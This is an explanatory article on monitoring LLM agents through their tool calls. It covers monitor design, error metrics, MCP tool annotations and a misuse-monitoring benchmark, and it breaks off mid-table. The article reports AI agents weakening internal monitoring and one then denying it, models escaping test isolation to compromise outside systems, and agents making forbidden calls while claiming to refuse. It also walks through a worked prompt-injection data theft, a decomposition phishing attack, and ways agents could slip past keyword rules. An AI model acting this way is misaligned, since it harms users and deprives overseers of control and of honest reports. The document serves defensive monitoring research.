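# Monitoring LLM agents by their actions: tool calls, API requests and file access as evidence of safety

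## Agents, traces and monitors

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop and acts through tools. It can search a folder, send an email or execute a program, read the result, and continue until it finishes the task or hits a limit. The term has no settled definition. In its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, uses a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues a user's goal with the help of external tools. This definition covers both a chat assistant connected to someone's calendar and a large group of agents that hand work to one another.

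An agent that can use tools can also do damage with them. The standard safeguard is a monitor, a second system that reads the record of a run and can raise an alarm or stop the agent. Its designers must choose whether it scores each token the model writes, each action the agent takes, each turn of the loop, or the whole run. This choice affects what the monitor can catch, how early it can catch it, and how often it raises false alarms.

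### The agent loop

Most agents share the same simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, the OpenAI coding agent that runs on a user's own machine. Software combines the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's message into one text, the prompt. It converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model takes these tokens as input and produces new ones one at a time, which the software converts back into text. That text either answers the user or contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function. A tool call to read a file, for example, contains the function's name (`shell`), its arguments (the command `cat README.md` and a folder to run it in) and an identifier. The command does not run until the Codex program executes it. The program then appends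 the output to the prompt under the same identifier and calls the model again with the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call in it.

The model never accesses a file or a mail server directly. It sends a request to ordinary software, and before that software carries out the request, another program can inspect it and refuse it.

The model also writes very little of the text it works from. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on tasks in simulated office, shopping and finance software, with a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that described more than 300 tools. Over an average of 11 rounds of tool calls, the model generated 901 tokens and the tools returned 1,750, so the model wrote less than 3% of the total, including the prompt.

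All this text sits in the model's context, which has a maximum size. When a long run approaches the limit, agent software commonly replaces the older history with a summary. Anthropic warns in the documentation for its Agent SDK (a kit for building agents on the loop behind its Claude Code program) that the summary may not preserve specific instructions from early in a conversation. The trace, the ordered record of all events in one run, therefore differs from the context, and a monitor that reads only the current context can miss what happened early in the run.

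Developers do not agree on what a "turn" is, so an error rate "per turn" means little unless the reader knows which definition its author used. Bolin uses the word for everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, which can include hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic uses it for a single pass through the loop. In its worked example, an agent fixes some failing tests in four turns: it runs the tests, then reads two files, then edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports back. GitHub's *The agent loop* likewise equates each pass with exactly one call to the model. From here on, a turn means one pass through the loop, made up of one call to the model and any tool calls it triggers.

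### An example: the invoice run

Suppose a user asks an office agent to summarize the month's invoices, and an outsider has hidden an instruction in one of them.

| Event | What happens | Tool call | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user asks for a summary of this month's invoices by email | none | the request |
| 2 | The agent lists the invoice folder | `list_files("invoices")` | the file names |
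| 3 | The agent reads an invoice that contains a planted instruction | `read_file("invoices/0417.txt")` | the invoice, with a line that orders customers.csv sent to an outside address |
| 4 | The agent reads customers.csv | `read_file("customers.csv")` | the customer records |
| 5 | The agent emails that file to the outside address | `send_email(to=outsider, attach="customers.csv")` | "sent" |
| 6 | The agent emails the summary to the user | `send_email(to=user, body=summary)` | "sent" |

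A full log would list every tool call and every result separately, eleven entries in all. The table combines each call with its result to keep the numbering short.

This attack is a prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had given it. Tests and real attacks have closely resembled this example. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried such attacks on an agent built on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the tasks it added included sending all of a user's cloud files to an unknown recipient, and that attacks written specifically for that model raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a 2025 email stating that ChatGPT had full authorisation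 to process employee profiles. The attack worked in half of the test runs. OpenAI analyses such cases in terms of a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In the invoice run, event 3 supplies the source and event 5 the sink.

The attacker can also be the user. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful request into parts that each look harmless, and the agent carries them out one by one.

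The invoice run can be divided into tokens or actions. The tokens are word fragments. For event 5, the model outputs fragments such as `send`, `_email`, parts of an address, `customers` and `.csv`, any of which could appear in a legitimate email. The run has five actions, events 2 to 6, because the user's request is not something the agent does. Events 5 and 6 are consequential actions because they have an effect outside the agent's own context. They call the same function and differ only in their arguments.

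The run also has five turns before any closing message if the model makes one call per pass. But the model could request both emails in the same pass, and a single turn's score would then have to cover both the theft and the errand. The whole run is one trace labeled harmful, and that label does not identify the event at which the data left.

### View, cadence and scoring rule

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by its view, cadence and scoring rule, a scheme that fits most monitors that people build. The view is the part of the trace that the monitor can read. The cadence is the set of points at which it gives a score. The scoring rule turns what the monitor has read into a number, often a degree of suspicion from 1 to 10, and the monitor raises a flag when that number reaches a chosen threshold.

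The narrowest view a monitor can have is the current action alone. Event 5 by itself shows only that the agent is emailing a customer file to an outside address, which is routine at some firms. A monitor with access to all the events so far can compare the email with the request in event 1 and find the planted line in event 3. Designers sometimes leave material out on purpose. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026), which looks for agents that covertly pursue their own aims, gives its monitors the user's queries, the tool calls and the tool outputs but removes the agent's internal reasoning. At other times the operator has little choice. For example, the reasoning entries that Codex receives consist of a readable summary and an encrypted block.

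Monitors vary just as widely in how often they score. Those in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* give a single score for a whole trace, while others score each message or action as it comes. Pramod and colleagues point out that a monitor can flag only where it gives a score. One that scores only user messages and tool results might catch the planted instruction when it arrives in event 3, but it can't score the outgoing email in event 5 before it is sent.

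Take a monitor that reads the full trace so far and scores each action just before it runs. Say it gives events 2 to 6 the scores 1, 1, 6, 9 and 2. With a threshold of 8 the first flag falls on event 5. With a threshold of 6 it falls on event 4, before the agent has even opened the customer file, and with a threshold of 10 the run passes without a flag. Write *C* for the set of scoring points, σ<sub>t</sub> for the score at point *t* and θ for the threshold. The first flag then falls at

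t* = min { t ∈ C : σ<sub>t</sub> ≥ θ },

and if no score reaches θ there is no flag at all.

### Blocking and later review

A blocking monitor scores a tool call after the model requests it and before it runs. In Anthropic's kit, a developer can attach a hook, which is code that the loop runs before each tool call. If the hook rejects the call, the tool does not run and the model receives the rejection message instead of a result. The agent then typically tries a different approach or reports that it cannot proceed. A rejection at event 5 would keep the customer file inside the firm and might still let the agent reach event 6. Pramod and colleagues model a harsher block that ends the run before the action executes, so the user would not get a summary. ChatGPT has a milder variant called Safe Url. According to OpenAI, when Safe Url detects that information from a conversation is about to go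 to a third party, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

Later review means reading the trace after the actions have run. It does not slow the agent, and it suits reversible damage, such as a bad edit to a file with a saved earlier version. It comes too late for event 5, because the firm can warn its customers but cannot recall the file.

Some monitors fall between these two arrangements. *Cadence* (2026), a paper on guidance for coding agents, describes LivePlan, a system that compares an agent's actions with known bad patterns, such as looping, and blocks the proposed action when it finds a match. The paper also describes monitors in which an LLM inspects the trace at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. If the LLM inspected the invoice run every three actions, an inspection would start after event 4, and its verdict might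 arrive before or after event 5.

### Measuring a monitor's errors

Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Google, in its machine-learning course, defines two further measures that papers on monitors often report. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

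F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table below shows the results of applying one hypothetical monitor to two sets of 1,000 traces. The first set contains 10 harmful traces, which is closer to ordinary traffic, where misuse is rare. The second contains 500, as a benchmark might.

| | 10 harmful, 990 harmless | 500 harmful, 500 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful traces flagged | 8 | 400 |
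| Harmless traces flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Precision | 7% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.14 | 0.84 |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but its F1 falls from 0.84 to 0.14 because harmful traces become rare. Pramod and colleagues therefore avoid F1 and report recall with the false-positive rate capped at 10%. Accuracy is an even worse measure, because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the traces in the first column correctly.

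All of these figures depend on the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds. Google's *Classification* lesson explains that AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than random guessing. Suppose two harmful traces score 9 and 4, and three harmless ones score 5, 3 and 2. The harmful trace scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

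A monitor with a high AUC can still be unusable, because part of the curve covers false-positive rates that no operator would accept. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* therefore counts only the area at false-positive rates from 0 to 20%. Coarse scores also limit how low the false-positive rate can go. If 15% of harmless traces receive the top score of 10, any threshold that flags traces will have a false-positive rate of at least 15%.

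The false-positive rate also depends on whether it counts actions or traces. Suppose a monitor checks 20 harmless traces of five actions each and wrongly flags two of the 100 actions. Its false-positive rate per action is 2%. Its rate per trace is 10% if the two flags fall in different traces and 5% if they fall in the same one. If each trace had 50 actions, the same 2% per action would produce 20 false flags, enough to flag all 20 traces if each fell in a different one.

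Recall also depends on whether it is measured per action or per trace. If events 4 and 5 of the invoice run both count as harmful, a monitor that flags only event 5 has a recall of 50% per action and 100% per trace. Per-trace recall usually counts a harmful run as caught if the monitor flags any event in it. A monitor that flagged only event 2, the listing of the invoice folder, would therefore also have a per-trace recall of 100%, even though the agent had not yet opened the invoice with the planted instruction.

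## What counts as a consequential action

An action is any operation that software outside the model carries out for the agent, usually a single tool call. It is consequential if it changes state or has an effect outside the agent's own context. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in nearly the same way, for tool calls that change application state or produce external effects. Issuing a refund or sending a document is consequential, but looking up a customer's record is not.

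Taken literally, either wording covers almost every action, since even a database lookup usually adds a line to a log. Lin and colleagues exclude such side effects by counting only changes to state that is relevant to the task. That works for a benchmark whose designers know the task, but it is too narrow for safety monitoring, because the changes an attacker wants often have nothing to do with what the user asked for. It makes more sense for a monitor to count every change except routine bookkeeping.

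### Acting without the evidence

Lin and colleagues wanted to know whether agents establish the facts that justify a consequential action before they take it. In their example, a user asks an agent to refund a duplicate charge. The agent should find the charge, verify that it is a duplicate and check that it qualifies for a refund. An agent that skips these checks may still refund the right charge by luck, and a test of the final state would then pass it. Lin and colleagues therefore write *R*(*a*) for the set of facts that an action *a* requires, and define

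Supported(a) ⇔ the agent establishes every r ∈ R(a) before a.

The facts can come from the task description or earlier tool results, but they must concern the right object. If an agent reads that charge C1 is $49.99, it has not established the amount of charge C2, even if the two amounts match.

SafeActBench has 656 invented cases from six fields, including healthcare, finance and smart-home control. In 86 cases the model only judges a proposed action. In the other 570 it must investigate with tools. After investigating, it should do nothing in 175 cases, take one action in 131, and take several dependent actions in 264. A program, not an LLM judge, checks each trace against the required facts. Human reviewers disagreed with the program on 5 of the 300 actions they examined.

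The study ran five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses (the software that runs the agent loop). The best of the ten combinations succeeded fully in 67.2% of cases and the worst in 37.7%. Many failures in the single-action cases came from acting too soon. In 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where the agent attempted an action, depending on the combination, it acted before completing the required investigation. Agents that investigated first finished correctly in 93.2% to 100% of runs for nine combinations and 83.3% for the tenth.

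Lin and colleagues then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases and reran three of the combinations. The agents still acted in about half of the runs (23, 20 and 23 of the 43 cases for the three combinations). Surprisingly, they acted less often, in 6, 10 and 6 cases, when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory.

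These rates measure how often agents act without checking first, which does not always cause harm. The cases are synthetic, and a firm's rules may well allow a refund that the agent never checked. The rates matter for monitoring because two refund calls with identical arguments can differ in whether the agent verified anything beforehand, and a monitor can learn this only from the earlier events.

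It is less clear whether a monitor could make that judgment reliably. On 100 single-action cases, three combinations of model and agent software recognized a valid, ready-made action 95% to 99% of the time when they received all the evidence. They succeeded in only 28% to 52% of the same cases when they had to investigate and act themselves. A stricter comparison used equal numbers of valid actions, wrong actions and actions that lacked evidence, and required only a verdict, whether the evidence was supplied or had to be found. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex each scored about 5 percentage points higher when the evidence was supplied. That advantage depended on evidence the researchers had selected, whereas a working monitor has to find the relevant events itself.

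### Four properties of an action

Correcting a typo in a shared document and wiring a payment are both consequential actions. To tell them apart, a monitor needs to check whether an action writes or only reads, whether anyone can undo it, whether it reaches outside the trusted environment, and whether someone with the authority to approve it did so. The table applies these four properties to three events from the invoice run and two other actions the same agent might take.

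| Action | Writes? | Can someone undo it? | Reaches outside? | Authorized? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read customers.csv (event 4) | no | nothing to undo | no | no |
| Email customers.csv to the outsider (event 5) | yes | no | yes | no |
| Email the summary to the user (event 6) | yes | no | no | yes |
| Move an old invoice to the trash | yes | yes | no | no |
| Look up an exchange rate on a public website | no | nothing to undo, but the site keeps the request | yes | depends on the firm's rules |

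Participants at a workshop of about 140 experts, which CAISI held with its parent agency, NIST, likewise proposed several ways to classify tools: by what they do, by what they can access and whether they can write, and by risk. Researchers who need a single number often merge these classifications. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) use keywords to sort tool calls into three risk tiers. Low-risk calls are mostly read-only lookups, medium-risk calls create or write something within limits, and high-risk calls log in somewhere, send something out or run dangerous code. On that scale, reading customers.csv would probably rank low, and both emails would rank high, although only one is theft.

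A read can matter more than a write when actions are ranked by context. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude score the risk of individual tool calls from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while autonomous cryptocurrency trading, which writes and is hard to reverse, averaged 2.2. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, which may explain part of the gap.

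Authorization is the hardest of the four to establish because it depends on what the user asked for and what the operator permits, and the tool call contains neither. Authorization also does not make an action safe, since in a decomposition attack the user authorizes every part of the harmful task.

### Labels that tools carry

Tool developers can declare some of these properties in advance. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a program called a server offers tools and the agent's software calls them. A server can attach four optional yes-or-no labels, called annotations, to each tool (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

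| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | Related property |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false | writing or reading |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something instead of only adding to it | true | reversibility, in part |
| `idempotentHint` | a client can safely repeat the call with the same arguments | false | none of the four |
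| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with an open set of outside entities | true | outside reach |

Whether an action is destructive is a separate question from whether it can be undone. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so an honest developer could set `destructiveHint` to false for `send_email`, even though nobody can recall the message. Moving a file to the trash removes it from its folder, but the user can restore it. "Outside" is also ambiguous, because it can mean anything beyond the company network or anything beyond one machine, depending on where the server runs.

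No annotation covers authorization. A developer attaches annotations to a tool before anyone makes a request, so `send_email` has the same annotations in events 5 and 6. An interest group within the Model Context Protocol project is considering whether to add annotations that can vary at run time.

A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the specification requires clients to distrust annotations unless they trust the server. Honest developers can also describe their tools incorrectly. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) recommends that developers disclose state changes and external data flows, and that clients check descriptions for consistency and isolate tools whose behavior is uncertain.

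Even an accurate label protects the user only if some software acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) describes two points at which a person can approve a destructive call. The application running the agent can prompt the user before it forwards the call, or the server can prompt the user through that application, if the application supports this. If it does not, the server must proceed or refuse without prompting the user, and the specification does not define which.

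Many tools have no useful label. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) sampled 195 working servers and found that 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) counted 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official registry in July 2026, though a single publisher strongly affects its figures. Of these tools, 65.8% had a value for `destructiveHint`, but most of those were also labeled read-only, which makes the value meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a destructiveness label that applied, and 3.1% were labeled destructive.

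A monitor that follows the cautious defaults must therefore treat most tools in the random sample as potentially destructive, which can cause false alarms. Labels are more useful inside a firm that runs its own servers and can vouch for them.

### How common consequential actions are

The most widely quoted figure comes from *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which studied 177,436 tools on public MCP servers. It found that the share of action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. The other categories were perception tools, which read data, and reasoning tools, which analyze it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sorted the tools, and human validators agreed with its sorting 81% of the time.

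The 65% figure is a share of downloads. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) repeat it in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* without mentioning this, and a reader could easily mistake it for a share of agents' actions. Stein had download data for 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. The data do not show whether any agent then called those tools. Action tools made up 36% of published tools when each tool was counted once. The rise in their share of downloads came mainly from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, which an agent can use to read a page as easily as to buy something. Developers are clearly installing more tools that can change things, but the study does not establish that 65% of tool calls change anything.

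Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API. Claude rated 0.8% as apparently irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand, link calls from the same run, or separate real work from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and the sampling gave extra weight to long runs with many file edits.

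Every irreversible change is consequential, so the 0.8% share of irreversible calls is roughly a minimum for the share of consequential calls in this traffic. The actual share must be higher, probably much higher, because ordinary file edits count too. If irreversible calls were spread randomly, a run of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of containing at least one. But they probably cluster in work such as customer service, so many coding runs would have none.

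### Hard cases

The definition works best when one tool call has one visible effect. Reading customers.csv in event 4 affects nothing outside the agent's context, so it is not consequential under this definition. Tatsat and Shater point out that tests of the final state alone can miss read-only calls like this one, because they leave that state unchanged. The tool call is the right unit for an access rule, which could refuse the read because summarizing invoices does not require customer records. But the theft happens when data flows from event 4 to event 5, so a monitor has to score the two events together.

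Such thefts combine private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally, a combination the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The Model Context Protocol blog concludes that risk depends on the whole session. A monitor could record that event 3 brought in untrusted text and event 4 brought in private data, then require approval for any later outgoing message.

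A single tool call that runs a shell command, such as `make deploy`, can start dozens of processes that write files and open network connections. The call is the right unit for blocking, because it is the last point at which the agent's software can refuse the whole batch. But the call is too coarse to show what happened, since its text may contain only the name of a script. The individual processes, file changes and connections are better evidence, and a monitor can find them in the operating system's event records.

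An action can take effect long after the agent performs it. Suppose an agent adds a line to a script that a server runs every night. The edit is a consequential action, though it is easy to undo until the script runs. The damage occurs when the server runs the script, which may be after the trace has ended, and the agent makes no tool call at that moment. The right unit to monitor is therefore the file, from the edit to its execution, and a blocking monitor should score the edit by what the code would do. Among the groups of calls that Anthropic published as examples, the one with the highest average risk, 6.0, consisted of code that would cause this kind of delayed harm by stealing access keys, disguised as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes that many of its riskiest groups were security tests.

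A tool call for a mouse click contains almost no information about the click's effect. `click(640, 412)` might open a menu or confirm a payment, and any label on the click tool is the same for both. A monitor also needs the screen the agent saw just before the click and, ideally, the application's record of what the button did. This case is becoming more common. General-purpose tools, such as those that operate a browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads in Stein's data, though Stein acknowledges that we can't learn what agents do with tools by counting them.

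An agent's answer can also cause harm, for example by disclosing a patient's records to someone with no right to see them. A monitor that scores only tool calls would record the lookup but miss the disclosure. It should assess the finished message and who receives it. If other software automatically publishes the agent's answers, publication is also a consequential action, even though the model never requested it through a tool.

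Agents can delegate work through a tool call whose main argument is a plain-language instruction. Stein counts tools for this among the action tools. The call has an effect outside the first agent's context because it starts a sub-agent, but the severity of that effect depends on the sub-agent's tools. An instruction to send out the customer list achieves little if the sub-agent has no access to files or email. The sub-agent's own tool calls are the better unit to assess, provided that the monitor can connect them to the instruction that caused them. A monitor that reads only the first agent's trace gets the instruction and whatever the sub-agent reported back.

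A required action that the agent never takes produces no event to score. If the agent in the invoice run failed to send the summary, a monitor could check every tool call and miss the failure. Tatsat and Shater list the missed tool call as a separate outcome, and Lin and colleagues' results show why this is needed. In the single-action cases, the model GLM-5.2 acted too early in 66% of runs with one harness and 29% with another, but failures from not acting at all rose from 1% to 37%. Judged by its actions alone, the agent would appear much improved, although it failed about as often as before. To catch such failures, a monitor can check each task requirement against the whole trace once a deadline passes or the run ends.

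## The case for judging actions rather than text

The argument for scoring what an agent does, rather than the text it reads and writes, has five premises:

1. Harm outside the conversation happens only through actions.
2. Actions are few and have named fields, so people can label them and rules can check them.
3. The software that executes an action also records it, so the record does not depend on the agent's own account.
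4. An action is a natural place to stop the agent.
5. One test of the action covers harm that starts with the user, a third party or the model.

All five are roughly true, and all five have exceptions large enough to change how someone should build a monitor. (A further argument, about how evidence adds up over many small scores, is statistical and does not depend on them.)

### Harm outside the conversation

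A model's output is only text until other software acts on it. In the invoice run, the customer records leave the firm because a mail program carries out the call in event 5. If the model had only typed the same email into its reply to the user, the outsider would have received nothing. Much larger incidents also happen through actions on other systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI models got around their isolation from the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

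A monitor could read only an agent's words if those words reliably predicted its actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested whether they do in six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It gave the models mock tools and harmful requests in fields such as pharmaceuticals and finance, and counted the runs in which a model made a forbidden call but refused in its final message. In one such run, the model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, although it had called `query_clinical_data` and `export_regulatory_document` with forbidden arguments. Even when the system prompt told the models to verify authorization before any call, 219 of about 4,500 runs with harmful requests ended this way. A monitor that read only the final message would have missed the forbidden calls in all 219.

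The refusal in these runs comes too late to prevent anything. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that open-weight models also issue the call before they decline in words. In a small pilot in the same study, models were trained on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals. The training carried over to tool calls in some models, but two others stopped calling tools for harmless requests as well.

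In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) posed each harmful request once as plain chat and once with tools available. With tools, the five models made an unsafe call for between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) of the requests they had refused in chat. Command R's figure is low largely because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so the results may partly reflect the change in wording. The models are also fairly small or old, but Cartagena and Teixeira found a related failure in much stronger ones. Neither group could eliminate the failure with a sterner system prompt.

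One objection is that text can do harm by itself, as when a reply discloses a patient's records. A reply can also persuade the user to paste a dangerous command into a terminal, causing damage outside the conversation without any tool call by the agent. The premise that harm comes from actions is strictly true only if the user's actions count too.

*Mind the GAP* illustrates how much the text can matter. Its headline measure excludes runs in which the final message reveals any of the personal data the researchers planted. In the remaining runs, if the forbidden call was only a lookup, the data went no further than the model's context. A separate measure, which Cartagena and Teixeira call LEAK, counts runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then put personal data in its reply. They treat LEAK as the more severe failure, and in those runs the text carries the data to someone.

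The case for scoring actions should be limited to what an agent does to other systems. The operator needs a separate check on what the agent tells people, though an agent that reconciles accounts overnight needs much less of this checking than one that talks to the public.

### Few events with named fields

An average run of the ComplexMCP tests has 11 rounds of tool calls and 901 generated tokens. A person can read the tool calls and mark the harmful ones, but couldn't sensibly do the same for individual tokens.

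A tool call also has named fields, which ordinary code can check. Gupta and colleagues wrote 20 rules that do this, one for each tool in their four domains. Some fire when a yes-or-no field is set to request protected data, such as health information with `include_phi=True`. Others fire when a field for an approval ticket is empty or contains something like `skip_approval`, when a message goes to an unapproved outside recipient, or when an argument contains words such as "evade". A rule that compares the `to` field with a list of approved addresses would stop event 5 of the invoice run and let event 6 through, without using a language model.

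The rules had a low false-positive rate, firing on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, depending on the model. Their recall is unknown, because the study uses the same rules to define which calls are unsafe. An agent could satisfy the approval rule, as described, with an invented but plausible ticket number, and could get past the keyword rules by avoiding the listed words.

The weakness is much more serious for tools whose main field is free text. A shell tool has a single important field, `command`, and someone could use it to steal customers.csv in many ways, such as a one-line upload, an encoded string that decodes itself, or a script the agent wrote earlier. A code interpreter has the same problem. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, so these cases are common.

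An operator can replace the shell with narrower tools where the work allows it. For example, an agent that only needs to restart a service can have a `restart_service` tool with one field. Where the agent needs a shell, an LLM monitor can read the commands, but it is then reading text again and loses much of the advantage of structured tool calls. A person can still label the commands, because there are far fewer of them than tokens and each one is a complete request.

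### A record the agent does not write

An agent can leave things out when it reports on its own work. If the agent in the invoice run tells the user only that it sent the summary, a reader of that message won't learn about event 5, but the mail program will have logged both emails. Pramod and colleagues built this situation into their benchmark's prompt injection traces by instructing the model that wrote them never to mention the injected task after completing it. The final report therefore omits the injected task, and the evidence is in the earlier events.

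Software can also record actions without influencing them. In one condition of *Mind the GAP*, a program checked every tool call against a set of rules and logged violations without intervening. The prompts, tool descriptions and tool results were the same as without the program, so the model had no sign that anything was recording it.

Judging an agent by its actions works only if the agent cannot change the record or disable the alerts. A coding agent with shell access may run on the same machine as the log, under an account that can edit it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened internal monitoring during coding tasks and that one of them then wrongly denied it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

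The operator therefore has to make the premise true. The log should go to a separate machine, through an account that can add entries but not delete them. The alarms need the same protection, because a complete log is of little use if no one receives the warning. An edit to the monitor's settings should count as a consequential action and trigger an alarm. An alarm should also go off if the monitor suddenly stops reporting. Even then, the log kept by the agent's own software contains only what the tools returned. If a compromised tool server reports a success that never happened, the log will contain the false result, and the operator can discover this only by checking the system that was supposed to change.

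### A place to stop the agent

A monitor that scored event 5 token by token would process `send_email` before any recipient appeared, when it would have no reason to flag the call. The whole request is available only once the call is finished, which is also the last point before it takes effect.

When Cartagena and Teixeira let their program block forbidden calls and remove personal data from tool results, all six models leaked less but attempted forbidden calls at the same rate as before. An operator who relies on blocking should expect the attempts to continue, and each one is another chance for the monitor to make a mistake.

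The harder objection is that an alarm on the decisive action may come late. Pramod and colleagues describe a decomposition attack of 72 messages, numbered from 0, in which the user wants a company's financial data. At message 14 the agent drafts an email to trick employees into revealing their passwords. At message 25 it announces the next step toward sending the email, which goes out soon afterwards. The agent then collects passwords from the replies and logs in to the company's portal as an employee. It mails the financial data to the attacker at message 68. A block at that point would keep the data inside the company, but the attacker would already have the passwords.

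A monitor can also score the earlier actions if it can read enough of the trace to understand them. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that reviews the whole trace as it develops, rather than single actions, and can pause the session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. An early alarm is much less disruptive when it pauses the run instead of ending it. Pausing doesn't solve the underlying problem that a drafted email does no damage and might belong to a legitimate security exercise. The agent's written reasoning sometimes reveals a plan before any action does, which is one argument for reading it too.

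### One test for harm from any source

An input filter has to check different places for different attacks. In a decomposition attack, the evidence is spread across the user's messages, and in a prompt injection, it is in a tool result. If the model itself is the source of the harm, the inputs may all look harmless. A monitor that rates the agent's current action can use the same prompt in all three cases. Research on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it works against its operators, already scores actions because it treats the model as the adversary.

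A monitor that applies one test can still use more than one piece of evidence. It has to read the earlier messages to recognize the email in event 5 as theft. On this view, the monitor should judge what the agent does and treat the messages from the user and the tools as context.

Pramod and colleagues tested this claim for the first two sources of harm, the user and a third party. Their benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic traces:

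| Part of the benchmark | Traces | Harmful | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | 1,165 | 582 | The user sends a harmful or harmless task in small parts, and the agent does them all |
| Decomposition with distractions | 582 | 582 | As above, with harmless requests inserted between the harmful ones |
| Refusals | 1,644 | 0 | Copies of harmful decomposition traces, cut at one of three points and ended with a refusal |
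| Prompt injection | 2,828 | 1,881 | A tool result contains a planted instruction, which the agent obeys or ignores |

The requests in the decomposition traces come from an existing dataset, DecomposedHarm, and the openings of the injection traces come from recorded runs of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, an open-weight Google model, wrote the rest, including the tool results, and no tools were run.

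### The harm window

Because per-trace recall gives credit for a flag anywhere in a harmful trace, Pramod and colleagues also measure whether the first flag comes at a useful time. They mark three points in each harmful trace:

- *E*, the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful
- *O*, the first message in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal
- *O*<sub>exec</sub>, the first tool call at or after *O*, which they take as the execution of that goal

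The harm window runs from the first harmful commitment to the execution:

W = [E, O<sub>exec</sub>].

If t* is the position of the monitor's first flag, the interval metric for one trace is

IC = 1 if E ≤ t* ≤ O<sub>exec</sub>, and 0 otherwise.

Averaging this over the harmful traces gives the share that the monitor flags in time. Ordinary recall is the sum of the shares flagged before, inside and after the window.

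In the password attack, *E* is message 25, *O* is message 67 and *O*<sub>exec</sub> is message 68, so the window covers 44 messages. A first flag on the draft at message 14 is too early to count, and one at message 71 is too late because the data has gone. Windows vary widely in length, with a median of 10 messages for decomposition and 2 for injection, where the agent usually commits to the planted instruction in one message and calls a tool in the next.

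The rule for when the window ends suits goals that a single call can achieve. In the invoice run, the agent would commit to the theft after reading the planted line in event 3, and the window would close at its next call, event 4, which only opens the customer file. A flag on event 5 would count as late, even though it would come in time to stop the file from leaving the firm. This probably had little effect on the published results, since late flags were rare, but it would matter to anyone who used the metric on attacks with several steps.

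### Detection results

The main comparison is between two monitors that both receive the whole conversation so far. The content monitor scores every message, including those from the user and the tools, and rates how malicious the tasks are as a whole. The action monitor scores only the agent's messages and rates the agent's current action, using everything else as context. The table shows results for both, with Gemma 4 as the monitoring model, and for two other action monitors. One reads only the agent's current message, and the other extracts suspicious quotations from the trace and then scores them. Recall and the share in the window are the best values each monitor could reach while flagging at most 10% of harmless traces.

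| Monitor | AUC, decomposition | Recall | In window | AUC, injection | Recall | In window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges content, whole conversation | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 | none | none |
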